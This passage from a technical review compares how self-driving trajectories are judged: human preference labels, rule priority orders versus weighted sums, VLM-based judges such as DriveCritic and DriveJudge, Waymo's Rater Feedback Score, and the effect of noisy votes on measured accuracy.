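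Consistent labels are easier to predict, but these reflect one person's judgement. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters and that the labels may be biased. The annotator also knew what the study was meant to show. The trajectories were randomly assigned to A and B, but this hides which one is human only if the annotator cannot tell from the picture.

They also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. All the 2021 models did poorly on such pairs, and removing them from the data raises the accuracy a good model can reach, so DriveCritic's 76.0% can't be compared directly with the 2021 forest's 82.3%. Some ambiguous pairs probably remained, since *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later removed another 304 from the test set for that reason.

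GPT-5 reached 82% on verified test labels when its prompt included instructions drawn from the written guideline for progress-only pairs, compared with 55.2% overall without them. Song and colleagues do not specify whether the 82% covers all the test pairs or only the progress-only ones, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Still, much of the annotator's judgement could apparently be put into words. A written guideline that a VLM applies to pictures lies between a rulebook and a learned preference model, and it needs no training on labelled pairs.

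Song and colleagues used this prompted GPT-5 to label the 1,938 progress-only training pairs. The judge therefore learned from labels that followed one person's guideline, and the test measured its agreement with that same person. Its accuracy on another driver's judgements could be quite different.

The DriveCritic paper lists other limits. The judge sees a single moment, so it can misread a changing traffic light. Its answers may depend on the wording of the prompt, it sometimes makes things up about unfamiliar scenes, and it takes far more computation than a formula. The paper predicts that better VLMs will reduce some of these problems and suggests using the judge alongside rule-based scores for the cases that fixed thresholds handle badly.

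### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

The self-driving car company Waymo collects ratings instead of choices between two trajectories. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each of the 479 recordings in the validation set, trained raters picked three possible trajectories, at least one of them good, and scored each from 0 to 10.

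The raters start from 10 and take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. The ratings are largely a hand-written weighted sum, with people instead of a program deciding what counts as a fault. Two inefficiencies can lower the score as much as one safety fault, which could not happen under a priority order with safety on top.

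The Rater Feedback Score then grades a new trajectory by how close it comes to the rated ones. For a rated trajectory with score s, the new one receives

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between the two trajectories divided by the distance allowed, calculated separately along the road and across it, whichever is larger. At 3 seconds, a car travelling at 40 km/h or more may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind and up to 1 metre to the side. The allowance is larger at 5 seconds and smaller for slow cars. The program takes the best result over the three rated trajectories, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

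A plan within the allowed distance of a trajectory rated 10 scores 10. If it is 20% outside that distance at both times, it scores 6.3. If it is 50% outside, the result is 3.2, which is raised to the minimum score of 4. A sensible plan that no rater considered also scores 4, as does an exact copy of a trajectory rated 2.

Song and colleagues object that these ratings are expensive to collect and that the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear without a public scoring guide. Xu and colleagues' list of deductions partly addresses the second objection. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still reports the score, averaged over eleven categories of situation.

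Xu and colleagues compare their score only with the average distance from the path the car took, and find a mild correlation across 19 submitted programs. They do not test a rulebook or a learned preference model against the ratings. Such a test could use up to three pairs per recording, for a total of 1,437 minus ties. But rule checks need the positions of other road users, and the released recordings contain only camera images, route instructions and the car's own motion. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for not using PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, because a program cannot easily measure the time to collision with something like a flock of birds.

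## DriveJudge: a trained model that decides which rules apply

DriveJudge, which Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA published in June 2026, uses a VLM to mark which rules are relevant to the scene. A program then computes the score from those rules alone. DriveJudge keeps the EPDMS formula, whereas DriveCritic replaced it with a VLM that picks the better drive itself.

### Switching rules on and off

For each drive, the VLM receives four video frames in order. Each frame combines the front camera image with an overhead map, and both show the car's path over the next four seconds. The VLM answers "Useful" or "Questionable" for each of seven rules: collisions, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. The prompt explains when a rule can be too strict. For example, lane keeping and driving direction may make little sense when a car moves over for roadworks.

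The program then computes the score

S = ∏ (g·s + 1 − g) × Σ g·w·s / Σ g·w

Here s is the sub-score for a rule, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. The switch g is 1 if the VLM marked the rule as useful and 0 if not. The product covers collisions, drivable area and driving direction, and the sums cover the other four rules. When g is 0, a rule in the product contributes a factor of 1, and a rule in the sums drops out of both. When every g is 1, the formula is close to EPDMS without its traffic-light check.

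Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane. One car crosses into the oncoming lane to pass it, and another waits behind it. Both have full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort. With weights of 5 for time to collision and progress and 2 for lane keeping and comfort, the scores are:

| Drive | Direction | Lane keeping | Progress | Score with all rules on | Score with direction and lane keeping off |
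|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes the obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |
| waits behind it | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Switching off the two rules reverses the ranking. The waiting car's score also falls slightly, because it no longer gets credit for keeping to its lane.

When DriveJudge switches off a rule, that rule has no influence. If the lane rule is off, a car that crosses the line just enough to pass gets the same marks for lane position as one that drives entirely in the oncoming lane. In the ScenicRules search for scenario-specific priorities, by contrast, a rule that moves down the order can still decide between drives that tie on the rules above it.

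The VLM can excuse a fault but cannot add one, so a drive with full marks on all seven rules scores 1 whatever the VLM outputs. None of the seven rules covers traffic lights, although Sun and colleagues' examples of unreasonable driving include a car that runs a red light. If that car drives smoothly and keeps its distance from other road users, DriveJudge cannot lower its score.

An engineer can see which rules were switched on and how the car scored on each. This is a more reliable explanation than DriveCritic's written reasoning, because the overall score is calculated from these values. But the VLM's output doesn't include a reason for switching a rule off.

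### Approval instead of a choice

Sun and colleagues cut 33,577 two-second windows from 10,732 longer segments of recorded driving and divided the windows into training and test data for the VLM. They asked people whether the driving was reasonable, not which of two drives was better.

A yes-or-no question suits recordings of real traffic, where only one drive exists for each scene. It can also record that a drive is bad, whereas a choice between two bad drives still produces a winner. But two approved drives may differ greatly in quality, and the answers depend on how strict each person is.

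Sun and colleagues publish no measure of how much their annotators agreed, so their data has no equivalent to the vote margins in the Reasonable Crowd data. Agreement can't be assumed on this kind of question. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three reviewers decided which responses to an obstacle were acceptable, and they often disagreed about whether the car should keep its lane or move aside, which is the choice DriveJudge makes whenever it switches lane keeping on or off.

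The recordings come from a collection that NVIDIA says covers 1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries. But DriveJudge's prompt tells the VLM that all signs and markings follow US rules and that vehicles drive on the right. These instructions would be wrong for any window from a country where vehicles drive on the left.

### From approvals to rule labels

The annotators judged each drive as a whole, but the VLM has to learn which individual rules apply, so Sun and colleagues inferred the labels for each rule. They marked a rule as irrelevant to a drive if the annotators approved the drive even though its sub-score for that rule was below a threshold. They marked every other rule as relevant, including all seven rules for any drive that the annotators rejected.

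The thresholds are 0.9 for collisions and time to collision, 0.7 for lane keeping and driving direction, 0.6 for comfort, 0.5 for progress and 0.4 for the drivable area. Sun and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the one whose rule labels produced scores that matched the human answers most often, 93.8% of the time. Much of this agreement is automatic, because when people approved a drive, any rule it scored low on is labelled as not applying. The remaining 6.2% probably includes many bad drives on which no rule scored low, such as the car at the red light. A VLM that reproduced every rule label would still make these errors.

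Sun and colleagues' examples of unreasonable driving include a car that cuts the corner on a left turn and crosses the oncoming lane. Suppose such a car scores 0.5 for driving direction, 0.6 for lane keeping and 1 for everything else. If the annotator rejects the drive, all the rules still apply and the score is 0.47. If the annotator misses the fault and approves the drive, both rules are labelled "irrelevant". This trains the VLM to ignore the two rules the car broke when it is given a picture of an ordinary left turn. If it learns to do so, the next car that cuts the corner like this will score 1.

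A mistaken rejection does less harm to the rule labels because it leaves every rule on, as EPDMS would. The errors that matter therefore all make the labels more lenient. One wrong label among thousands will hardly affect the VLM, but a fault that annotators regularly overlook could affect it more.

Even a correct approval can produce a wrong rule label. A person may think that a car drifted too far out of its lane but still find the drive acceptable overall. The labels cannot record that the lane-keeping rule applied but the drive's other qualities outweighed the breach. If a car had a good reason to leave its lane but also braked harshly for no reason, one approval can label both the lane-keeping and comfort rules as not applying.

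The prompt also doesn't match the labels. It tells the VLM to judge only whether a rule is useful in the scene, not whether the car broke it, but a rule can only be labelled "irrelevant" if the car scored badly on it. If two cars meet the same roadworks and people approve of both, lane keeping may be labelled irrelevant for the car that moved over and relevant for the one that did not.

The collision rule follows the same procedure. The prompt describes collisions as always critical, but the VLM is trained to ignore the rule when people approve a drive with a collision score below 0.9. DriveJudge therefore lacks the guarantee that Helou and colleagues valued in a rulebook with collisions at the top. Fixing the collision switch at 1 would restore part of that guarantee, because the formula would then give zero to every drive with a collision score of zero.

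In another set of driving labels, such excuses can mislabel most of the candidate paths in a scene. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the data behind GTRS-Dense, a program that scores 16,384 candidate paths in each scene. Its labels include NAVSIM's correction for human rule-breaking, which counts every candidate as having kept a rule if the human driver broke it. The correction applied to lane keeping in 9,982 of 103,288 scenes. In the median affected scene, 14,391 candidates had broken the rule.

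Guo and colleagues then tested whether the trained program could still identify paths that broke the lane-keeping rule. It ranked a path that kept the rule above one that broke it 98% of the time in the median scene without the correction, but 71% of the time in scenes where the human driver had left the lane. The two groups had similar numbers of failing paths. Further training on the labels without the correction raised the lower figure by 11 to 13 points but did not close the gap, so the scenes where the driver left the lane may also be harder. The parallel with DriveJudge is inexact because its labels excuse one drive at a time, not every path in a scene.

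Asking people more specific questions would avoid much of the guesswork. Annotators for *DriveFoundry* (2026) record separately whether a drive has a problem with safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance or keeping to its route. A person could then approve of leaving the lane but still object to the braking. Each drive would take more work to annotate.

### The test on single drives

Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 1,083 windows and report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable drive has a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

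| Method | Trained on the approvals | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VLM gives the score itself | no | 50.06 |
| VLM switches rules | no | 56.13 |
| EPDMS | no | 57.67 |
| Image classifier | yes | 58.39 |
| VLM gives the score itself | yes | 68.67 |
| VLM switches rules | yes | 77.95 |
| DriveJudge-8B, the largest version | yes | 78.90 |

Sun and colleagues attribute DriveJudge's results to combining a VLM's common sense with exact rules. The table supports this only after training. An untrained VLM that switched rules on and off did slightly worse than EPDMS, which leaves them all on, so common sense alone did not help it choose. Training added about 22 points to the version that switches rules and about 19 to the version that gives the score itself. After training, the version that switches rules did about 9 points better than the other.

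AUC is more informative than accuracy here because people approved of 76.7% of the test windows, so a program that calls every window reasonable would be right 76.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than that, with an accuracy of 76.71%.

Accuracy also hides large differences between judges. The test has about 831 reasonable and 252 unreasonable drives. A judge that rejects nothing finds no bad driving, yet it has the same accuracy as a judge that correctly rejects 100 unreasonable drives and wrongly rejects 100 reasonable ones.

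Sun and colleagues therefore also report average precision for unreasonable drives. This is the share of drives at the bottom of a method's ranking that are unreasonable, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 23, the percentage of unreasonable drives in the test. EPDMS scored 26.34 and DriveJudge-8B scored 59.04. By this measure, EPDMS is hardly better than chance at finding bad driving, and DriveJudge is much better but still far from reliable.

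The general models in these tests date from August 2025 (GPT-5) and the first half of 2026 (GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1). *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) includes the newer GPT-5.5 in a different test, made up of questions about driving videos. GPT-5.5 answered 94.0% of the driving reasoning questions correctly, compared with 93.6% for GPT-5 and 93.2% for people. On questions about how things move, GPT-5.5 scored only 68.9% and GPT-5 66.6%, while people scored 86.7%.

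These results support DriveJudge's design, in which a program measures distances and speeds and the VLM judges the situation. But the VLM especially needs to recognise unusual situations, because a rule may not apply in them. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses open questions about such scenes, GPT-5's answers matched the reference answers only about 35% of the time.

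### The test on pairs

DriveJudge can also compare two drives by scoring each and picking the one with the higher score. Sun and colleagues tested this on 862 of the 1,166 DriveCritic test pairs, after training DriveJudge further on 3,597 of the 4,564 training pairs. In this second stage, the VLM received a reward when its switches gave the preferred drive the higher score.

| Method | Accuracy |
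|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 55.45% |
| EPDMS | 56.50% |
| Image classifier | 64.80% |
| Distance from the human path | 70.53% |
| DriveCritic | 76.33% |
| DriveJudge-2B | 80.63% |
| DriveJudge-8B | 82.83% |

Sun and colleagues claim a gain of 6.5 points over DriveCritic, which is the difference between the last figure in the table and DriveCritic's, or 56 pairs. The figures for GPT-5 and the image classifier don't belong to this test. They are the same as those that Song and colleagues published for all 1,166 pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 862 gives either percentage, even averaged over two runs.

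After the first training stage, which used only approvals, DriveJudge-2B had an accuracy of 58.82% on the pairs, about two points above EPDMS. Learning which faults people excuse was evidently not enough to predict which of two drives they prefer. The second stage raised accuracy to 80.63%, but without the first stage it raised accuracy only from 56.38% to 56.50%.

Sun and colleagues chose settings for the second stage by comparing accuracy on what appear to be the same 862 pairs, which makes the final figure somewhat optimistic. With the settings they rejected, DriveJudge-2B scored between 77.63% and 79.35%, still above DriveCritic.

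Removing 304 test pairs as ambiguous is a more serious problem. According to their appendix, Sun and colleagues picked these pairs out by hand, and typically both drives in a pair were safe and differed only slightly in progress. The published figures show which pairs these probably were.

One drive in every DriveCritic pair is the human path itself, so the method that measures distance from the human path always picks that drive. Its score of 70.53% therefore means that the label favours the human drive in 608 of the 862 pairs. Before filtering, the figure was 912 of 1,166. Both numbers fell by 304, so every pair that Sun and colleagues removed had a label favouring the human drive.

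The original test set has exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower, human drive. EPDMS gets all of these wrong. It matched about 483 labels before the filtering and 487 after, so the filter removed almost no pairs that EPDMS had got right. The filter therefore seems to have removed all 304 of these pairs and kept all 199 progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the faster drive.

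DriveJudge's formula is poorly suited to the missing pairs. In a progress-only pair, both drives have full marks on everything except progress. The faster drive wins if the progress rule is on for both, and they tie at 1 if it is off for both. The slower drive can win only if the VLM turns the rule off for it but leaves it on for the faster drive, and the faster drive has less than full marks on progress. DriveCritic avoids this problem because it picks the winner directly.

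DriveJudge-8B matched 714 of the 862 labels. If it had got all 304 missing pairs wrong, its accuracy on the full set would be 61%. If it had got half of them right, its accuracy would be 74%, slightly below DriveCritic's original 76.0%. If Sun and colleagues used the published DriveCritic model, it may also have been at a disadvantage on the filtered pairs, because its training pairs sometimes favoured the slower drive. The 6.5-point difference therefore does not establish that DriveJudge is the better judge of the original pairs.

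The DriveJudge paper also describes the origin of these labels differently from Song and colleagues, whose main author judged every test pair. The DriveJudge appendix does not resolve the difference.

Sun and colleagues used DriveJudge to score eight driving programs on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes. All eight scored higher than under EPDMS, and the best program's score rose from 0.865 to 0.924. Sun and colleagues suggest that rule-based scores underestimate modern programs, but DriveJudge would tend to give higher scores anyway because it mainly works by excusing low ones. The ranking stayed the same except that the third and fourth programs swapped places.

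## When choices cannot tell a priority order from a weighted sum

In the 2021 test, logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, was 79.1% accurate, and the rulebook with its decision tree, which uses a priority order, was 78.4% accurate. These accuracies don't show how often the two models chose differently. They could have differed on anywhere from 0.7% of pairs (about 12), if their errors overlapped as much as possible, to 42.5% (about 715), if they never erred on the same pair. Human choices can be evidence for a weighted sum over a priority order, or the reverse, only on pairs where the two disagree, and there are many pairs on which they cannot disagree.

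### Yes-or-no rules

If a program records only whether a drive keeps each rule (0) or breaks it (1), a weighted sum can reproduce any strict priority order. With four rules, the weights can be 8, 4, 2 and 1, from highest priority to lowest. Breaking all three lower rules gives a sum of 7, which is less than the 8 for breaking the top rule alone. The sum is the binary number whose digits are the four scores. The larger of two binary numbers is the one with a 1 at the first digit where they differ. Likewise, a priority order ranks as worse the drive that breaks the highest rule on which the two drives differ.

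Chang and colleagues use such weights in the "error value", which measures how seriously a drive breaks a rulebook. A rule's weight is 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all the broken rules. Their example has four rules with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. The last two have the same weight because no rule ranks below either of them. A drive that breaks the top rule (against collisions) and one of the lowest (on clearance to the right) has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

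For yes-or-no rules, the error value preserves every strict ranking the rulebook gives, but it can also rank drives that the rulebook leaves incomparable. If rule A ranks above rule B, and rule C is incomparable with both, the weights are 2 for A and 1 each for B and C. A drive that breaks only C then gets a better error value than one that breaks only A, although the rulebook ranks neither above the other.

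In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) plan a car's path using weights that rise steeply with each rule's priority. Keeping the lowest-priority rule earns a reward of *a*, keeping the next earns *a*², and so on. They set *a* to 2.01, so each rule is worth more than all the lower rules combined. To distinguish between drives that keep the same rules, they add to each drive's reward the average margin by which it keeps or breaks the rules.

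The priorities have no effect on this tie-break. Suppose two drives both break the higher-priority of two rules and keep the other. The first drive has margins of −0.9 and +0.9, and the second has −0.2 and +0.1. The averages are 0 and −0.05, so the first drive wins even though it breaks the top rule by much more. A rulebook with graded violation scores would prefer the second drive.

On yes-or-no scores, logistic regression could learn any strict order of 14 rules, using weights from 1 to 8,192. But a strict order cannot reproduce every weighted sum. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, breaking the first rule is worse than breaking either of the others but better than breaking both, and no strict order gives all three rankings. People's choices about yes-or-no rules can therefore show that they do not follow a strict order, but if they do follow one, their choices can never rule out a weighted sum.

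In 1996 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two forms by testing one-reason decision rules against regression on the question of which of two German cities is larger. Both methods used yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. A one-reason rule goes through the facts in a fixed order and decides by the first one that separates the two cities, while regression weighs all the facts together. The one-reason rule did about as well as regression. Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured success against the cities' real populations, so the result shows that a one-reason rule can be accurate, but not that people use one. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) cites six studies published between 1975 and 2007 as evidence that people do reason this way.

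### Breaches of different sizes

The equivalence breaks down when violation scores can take any size. Suppose rule S, on keeping to the correct side of the road, ranks above rule K, on clearance from parked vehicles. One drive crosses the centre line and leaves full clearance. The other stays on its side but falls 0.8 metres short of the required clearance. The priority order prefers the second drive however small the crossing is. If K has a weight of 1, a weighted sum agrees only when S has a large enough weight:

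| Distance over the line | Weight needed on S |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | more than 2 |
| 0.1 m | more than 8 |
| 0.01 m | more than 80 |
| 0.001 m | more than 800 |

For any fixed weight w, a crossing of less than 0.8/w metres reverses the choice.

Fixed weights can reproduce a priority order if the scores move in fixed steps and have a maximum. If every score is a whole number from 0 to M, the weights can be 1, M + 1, (M + 1)² and so on, from the lowest rule to the highest. Setting M to 1 gives the powers of two. For S and K in whole centimetres up to 100, a weight of 101 on S and 1 on K is enough. With 14 such rules, the top weight would be 101¹³, or about 10²⁶. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so when the top rule is breached, rounding would erase breaches of the lowest rules from the total.

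Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for planning in *Lexicographic Descent*. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, comparing items by the first place where they differ, and Censi and colleagues note that a rulebook with a single ranking of all its rules orders drives in this way. Penlington and colleagues use a weighted sum with a parameter k. As k grows, each rule's weight becomes negligible compared with the weight of the rule above it. For any two drives, the sum agrees with the priority order once k is large enough, but how large k must be depends on the two drives, and in general no single value works for every pair.

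They also cite a stronger result, that no overall score of any kind can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Each possible score on S would need its own interval of overall scores, to leave room for different scores on K. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that the others don't. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be enough intervals.

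Votes that fit a strict priority order do not rule out a weighted sum, because steep enough weights can produce the same choices on any finite set of pairs.

### Informative pairs

Suppose drive x is better than drive y by an amount a on S, while y is better by an amount b on K. An order with S first picks x. A weighted sum picks x if

w_S × a > w_K × b, or equivalently b/a < w_S/w_K

The two forms therefore disagree only when b/a is larger than the ratio of the weights, which requires a small difference on the high rule and a large one on the low rule. If S has four times the weight of K, the forms make the same choice between a crossing of 0.5 metres and a shortfall of 0.8 metres, but different choices if the crossing is 0.1 metres.

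If one of two drives is better on both rules, every priority order and every weighted sum with positive weights picks it. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that no method can recover the weights from error-free answers about such pairs, however many there are. A model could predict all the answers correctly and still have the wrong weights.

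The pair from 2021 in which all 14 annotators accepted a slight crossing to avoid passing much too close is informative. It counts against putting S above K, but it fits both a weighted sum and an order with K first. A second pair with the sizes reversed is needed to test that order as well:

| Pair | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Assumed human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | crosses by 0.1 m | 0.8 m short of the clearance | drive 1 |
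| B | crosses by 1.5 m | 0.1 m short of the clearance | drive 2 |

An order with S first gets pair A wrong and one with K first gets pair B wrong, but a sum with equal weights gets both right. If the pairs came from different scenarios, a search for the best order in each, such as the greedy swapping of Chang and colleagues, would put K first for pair A and S first for pair B. Choices made with fixed weights can therefore look as if they came from priorities that change with the context.

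A priority order that ignores crossings of less than 0.2 metres also gets both pairs right. More pairs could separate it from a weighted sum. People who judged by this order would reject a crossing of 0.3 metres to avoid a shortfall of 0.8 metres, but accept a crossing of 0.19 metres to avoid a shortfall of 0.01 metres. A weighted sum would need a weight on S above 2.67 to match the first judgement and below 0.053 to match the second, so it could not match both.

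Researchers can find informative pairs efficiently by choosing each question based on earlier answers, as Sadigh did. Ge and colleagues prove that this can recover the weights of a weighted sum. Helou and colleagues picked scenarios in which rules conflict, but a conflict can't distinguish a priority order from a weighted sum if both resolve it the same way. The accuracy of their regression and rulebook on only the pairs where the two disagreed would be better evidence about the form of people's judgements than the overall figures are.

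Vote shares contain information that the "better" and "worse" labels leave out. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a 60% majority implies a smaller difference in overall score than a 95% majority. Even a pair where one drive wins on every rule then tells us something about the weights, as Ge and colleagues point out.

### Seven scenarios seen from above

One study shows that a priority order can do well on votes that contain almost no evidence for it. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (October 2026), Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues tested a hand-written order on bird's-eye views (BEV), which show the road from above. They used a program called BEVFusion to detect road users and map the road surface in scenes from recorded traffic. They drew two possible paths for the car in each of seven scenes, with all other road users standing still.

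The order ranks a safety score first, the distance left to a target second, and the length of the path third. The safety score subtracts points for each step in which the car overlaps another road user or a walkway. Twenty-one participants watched short videos of both paths side by side and picked one. One participant skipped the last scenario, which leaves 146 votes.

In each cell below, the first number belongs to the path that the order prefers:

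| Scenario | Safety score | Distance to target | Path length | Votes for the preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collision with a vehicle | 0, −160 | 0, 0 | 60, 60 | 21 of 21 |
| 2. Driving on a walkway | 0, −71 | 0, 0 | 75, 69 | 21 of 21 |
| 3. Longer route | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 85, 97 | 19 of 21 |
| 4. Stopping short of the target | 0, 0 | 0, 8 | 87, 84 | 15 of 21 |
| 5. Both miss the target | 0, 0 | 14, 29 | 109, 95 | 15 of 21 |
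| 6. Collision with a pedestrian | 0, −100 | no target | 76, 61 | 20 of 21 |
| 7. Collision with a cyclist | 0, −120 | no target | 72, 79 | 13 of 20 |

The priority order matched 124 of the 146 votes, or 84.9%. Putting distance before safety also matched 124, because whenever the paths differ on one of these criteria, the other is tied or does not apply. Pohl and colleagues describe the result as robust to the order of these two criteria. But the votes contain no evidence about that order, so they cannot show that it doesn't matter.

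The votes do provide evidence about where path length belongs in the order. Moving it ahead of distance reverses the predicted choices in scenarios 4 and 5, which lowers the number of matches to 106. Putting path length first, followed by distance and then safety, gives only 66 matches.

Pohl and colleagues also tried a sum with equal weights, which matched only 65.1% of votes in expectation. They first rescaled each criterion within each scenario, so two paths that differed on a criterion scored 0 and 1, however large the difference. In scenario 4, a difference of 3 in path length therefore counted as much as a difference of 8 in distance. The sum tied in four scenarios, and each tie counted as matching half the votes. The low match is not evidence against weighted sums, because weights of 4, 2 and 1 on the same rescaled values would have reproduced the priority order.

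Even with equal weights, a weighted sum of the original numbers prefers the same path as the priority order in all seven scenarios, so it also matches 124 votes. The sum adds the safety penalty, the distance and the path length, and the path with the lower total is preferred. The totals are 75 against 140 in scenario 2 and 87 against 92 in scenario 4. The closest result is in scenario 5, with 123 against 124.

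Pohl and colleagues did not test a learned model, but no learned model that makes one choice per scenario could have scored higher than the priority order, because the order already picks the majority's choice every time. The remaining 22 votes went against the majority, including seven for the path that hits the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was probably hard to see in the simplified picture.

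They suggest adding scenarios that set safety against progress and path length. For example, one path could enter a walkway for one step and reach the target, while another of equal length stays off the walkway but stops 30 grid squares short. A safety-first order would pick the path that stays off the walkway, and a distance-first order would pick the one that reaches the target. The sum of the original numbers would also pick the path that reaches the target, so distinguishing it from the distance-first order would require more pairs, with longer stretches on the walkway.

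### Learning the order from choices

Censi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that data could supply some of a rulebook's priorities. Methods for learning an order already existed outside driving. According to Hüyük and colleagues, most of these methods start from a given list of attributes and learn only the order in which people compare them. Some learn a tree instead, in which the order of later comparisons depends on the outcome of earlier ones.

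The method of Hüyük and colleagues, called LORI, learns several reward functions together with their order. Each reward has a threshold ε, below which people treat a difference as insignificant. If d is the reward of x minus the reward of y, the chance that x is significantly better on that reward is

1 / [1 + exp(−α(d − ε))]

where a larger α means more consistent answers. The chance that y is significantly better has the same form, with −d in place of d. The rest is the chance that neither is significantly better, in which case the next reward decides. With a single reward, an ε of 0 and an α of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

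For the two driving rules, let each reward be minus the violation in metres, with S first, ε = 0.5 and α = 10 for both. One car stays on its side but is 1 metre short of the clearance, and another crosses the line by 0.1 metres with full clearance. Under the model, the car that crosses has a 98% chance of being chosen. If it crosses by 1 metre instead, the car that stays on its side has a 99% chance. The model can therefore express the tolerance for small breaches that Helou and colleagues proposed. But because the threshold applies to differences between drives, the model's preferences can form a cycle.

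Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatments, where they knew the true form of the preferences. The simulated expert's first priority was for the average white blood cell count to reach 5, and only then did a smaller tumour matter. After training on 1,000 pairs, LORI predicted 92.4% of new choices correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single learned reward. When the expert instead used one weighted sum, LORI scored 96.9% and the single reward 97.0%.

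Using the wrong form lowered accuracy by only about three points, even in a simulation built around a priority order. The difference was clearer in the predicted probability of each choice, where the typical error was 0.10 for LORI and 0.21 for the single reward, though LORI's error varied widely between runs. Comparing predicted probabilities with vote shares may therefore identify the form better than counting correct labels.

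LORI can also imitate a weighted sum, so a good fit alone does not show that people follow priorities. Researchers also have to examine the learned rewards and thresholds. Hüyük and colleagues did this for liver transplants in the United States, using about 2.45 million preferences implied by which patient received each organ. They described each possible match by need, based on the patient's expected survival without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days of life the organ would bring.

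The first reward that LORI learned depended almost entirely on need, and the second almost entirely on benefit. If one patient's need was greater by more than 65 days, no difference in benefit could outweigh it. The single reward instead counted one day of need as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the differences were. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days and another would gain 200 more days from the organ, LORI ranks the first patient higher and the single reward ranks the second higher. Hüyük and colleagues find the priority for need plausible because US hospitals receive organ offers according to how sick their patients are, and doctors consider the benefit only when deciding whether to accept.

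Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend the theory in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identifying a condition under which preferences about step-by-step decisions require two ordered rewards instead of one. They address how to represent such preferences, not how to learn a priority order from people's choices.

None of the driving studies described so far fits a model like LORI to human votes. Fitting one might still reveal little about the lower priorities. In another simulation, Hüyük and colleagues generated 10,000 choices from ten ordered rewards and fitted models with one to ten rewards. Predictions stopped improving after seven rewards, because the last three mattered only when the options were nearly tied on all the higher ones. The lowest rules in a 14-rule order would be hard to learn for the same reason, since few pairs of drives are close enough on every higher rule for the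 lowest ones to decide.

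## How noisy votes and small samples limit the comparison

The rulebooks and the trained models with detailed results on the Reasonable Crowd data all have accuracies between about 76% and 82%. Gaps this small could mislead. The people who labelled the pairs often disagreed, so some labels may be wrong. The 1,682 pairs are also only a sample of possible driving situations, and the models might rank differently on another sample.

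### Why votes on a pair differ

A vote of 9 to 5 can come about in several ways. Some of the five may have clicked carelessly, or they may want something different from a car than the other nine do. The 14 voters may also be unrepresentative, and most drivers may agree with the five.

Careless votes pull every result towards a tie. If a share c of the votes are random clicks and careful voters would produce an inter-annotator agreement of a, the expected agreement is (1 − c) × a. With 10% random clicks, the expected agreement on a pair falls to about 0.9 even if careful voters are unanimous. Random clicks make the result less certain but don't change which drive is likely to win. They cannot have been very common, because 45% of pairs in the data have an agreement above 0.8. If 30% of votes were random and each pair had 14 votes, only about 36% of pairs would exceed 0.8, even if careful voters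 were unanimous on every pair.

Collecting more votes does not reduce real differences in people's preferences. If 70% of drivers prefer drive A and 30% prefer drive B, a thousand votes will still split about 70 to 30. The majority label becomes more certain, even though 30% of people disagree with it. Real differences therefore make individual votes hard to predict, but not the majority's choice.

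Showing people the same pair twice would help separate carelessness from real differences, because someone with a firm preference would usually repeat it. Helou and colleagues report no such test, but they recommend that annotators in future datasets comment on each choice, which could also help distinguish a considered minority view from a mistake.

The third cause, chance in who votes, can put the wrong drive ahead. Suppose that 60% of drivers prefer A and that 14 of them, picked at random, vote. B wins if A gets six votes or fewer, and the chance of this is

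Σ C(14, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(14−k), summed over k = 0 to 6,

where C(14, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 14. The result is about 15%. The chance of a 7–7 tie is about 16%, so A wins outright only 69% of the time. The risk falls quickly as opinion becomes more one-sided:

| Drivers who prefer A | B wins, 14 votes | Tie, 14 votes | B wins, 24 votes | Tie, 24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
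| 60% | 15.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| 70% | 3.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

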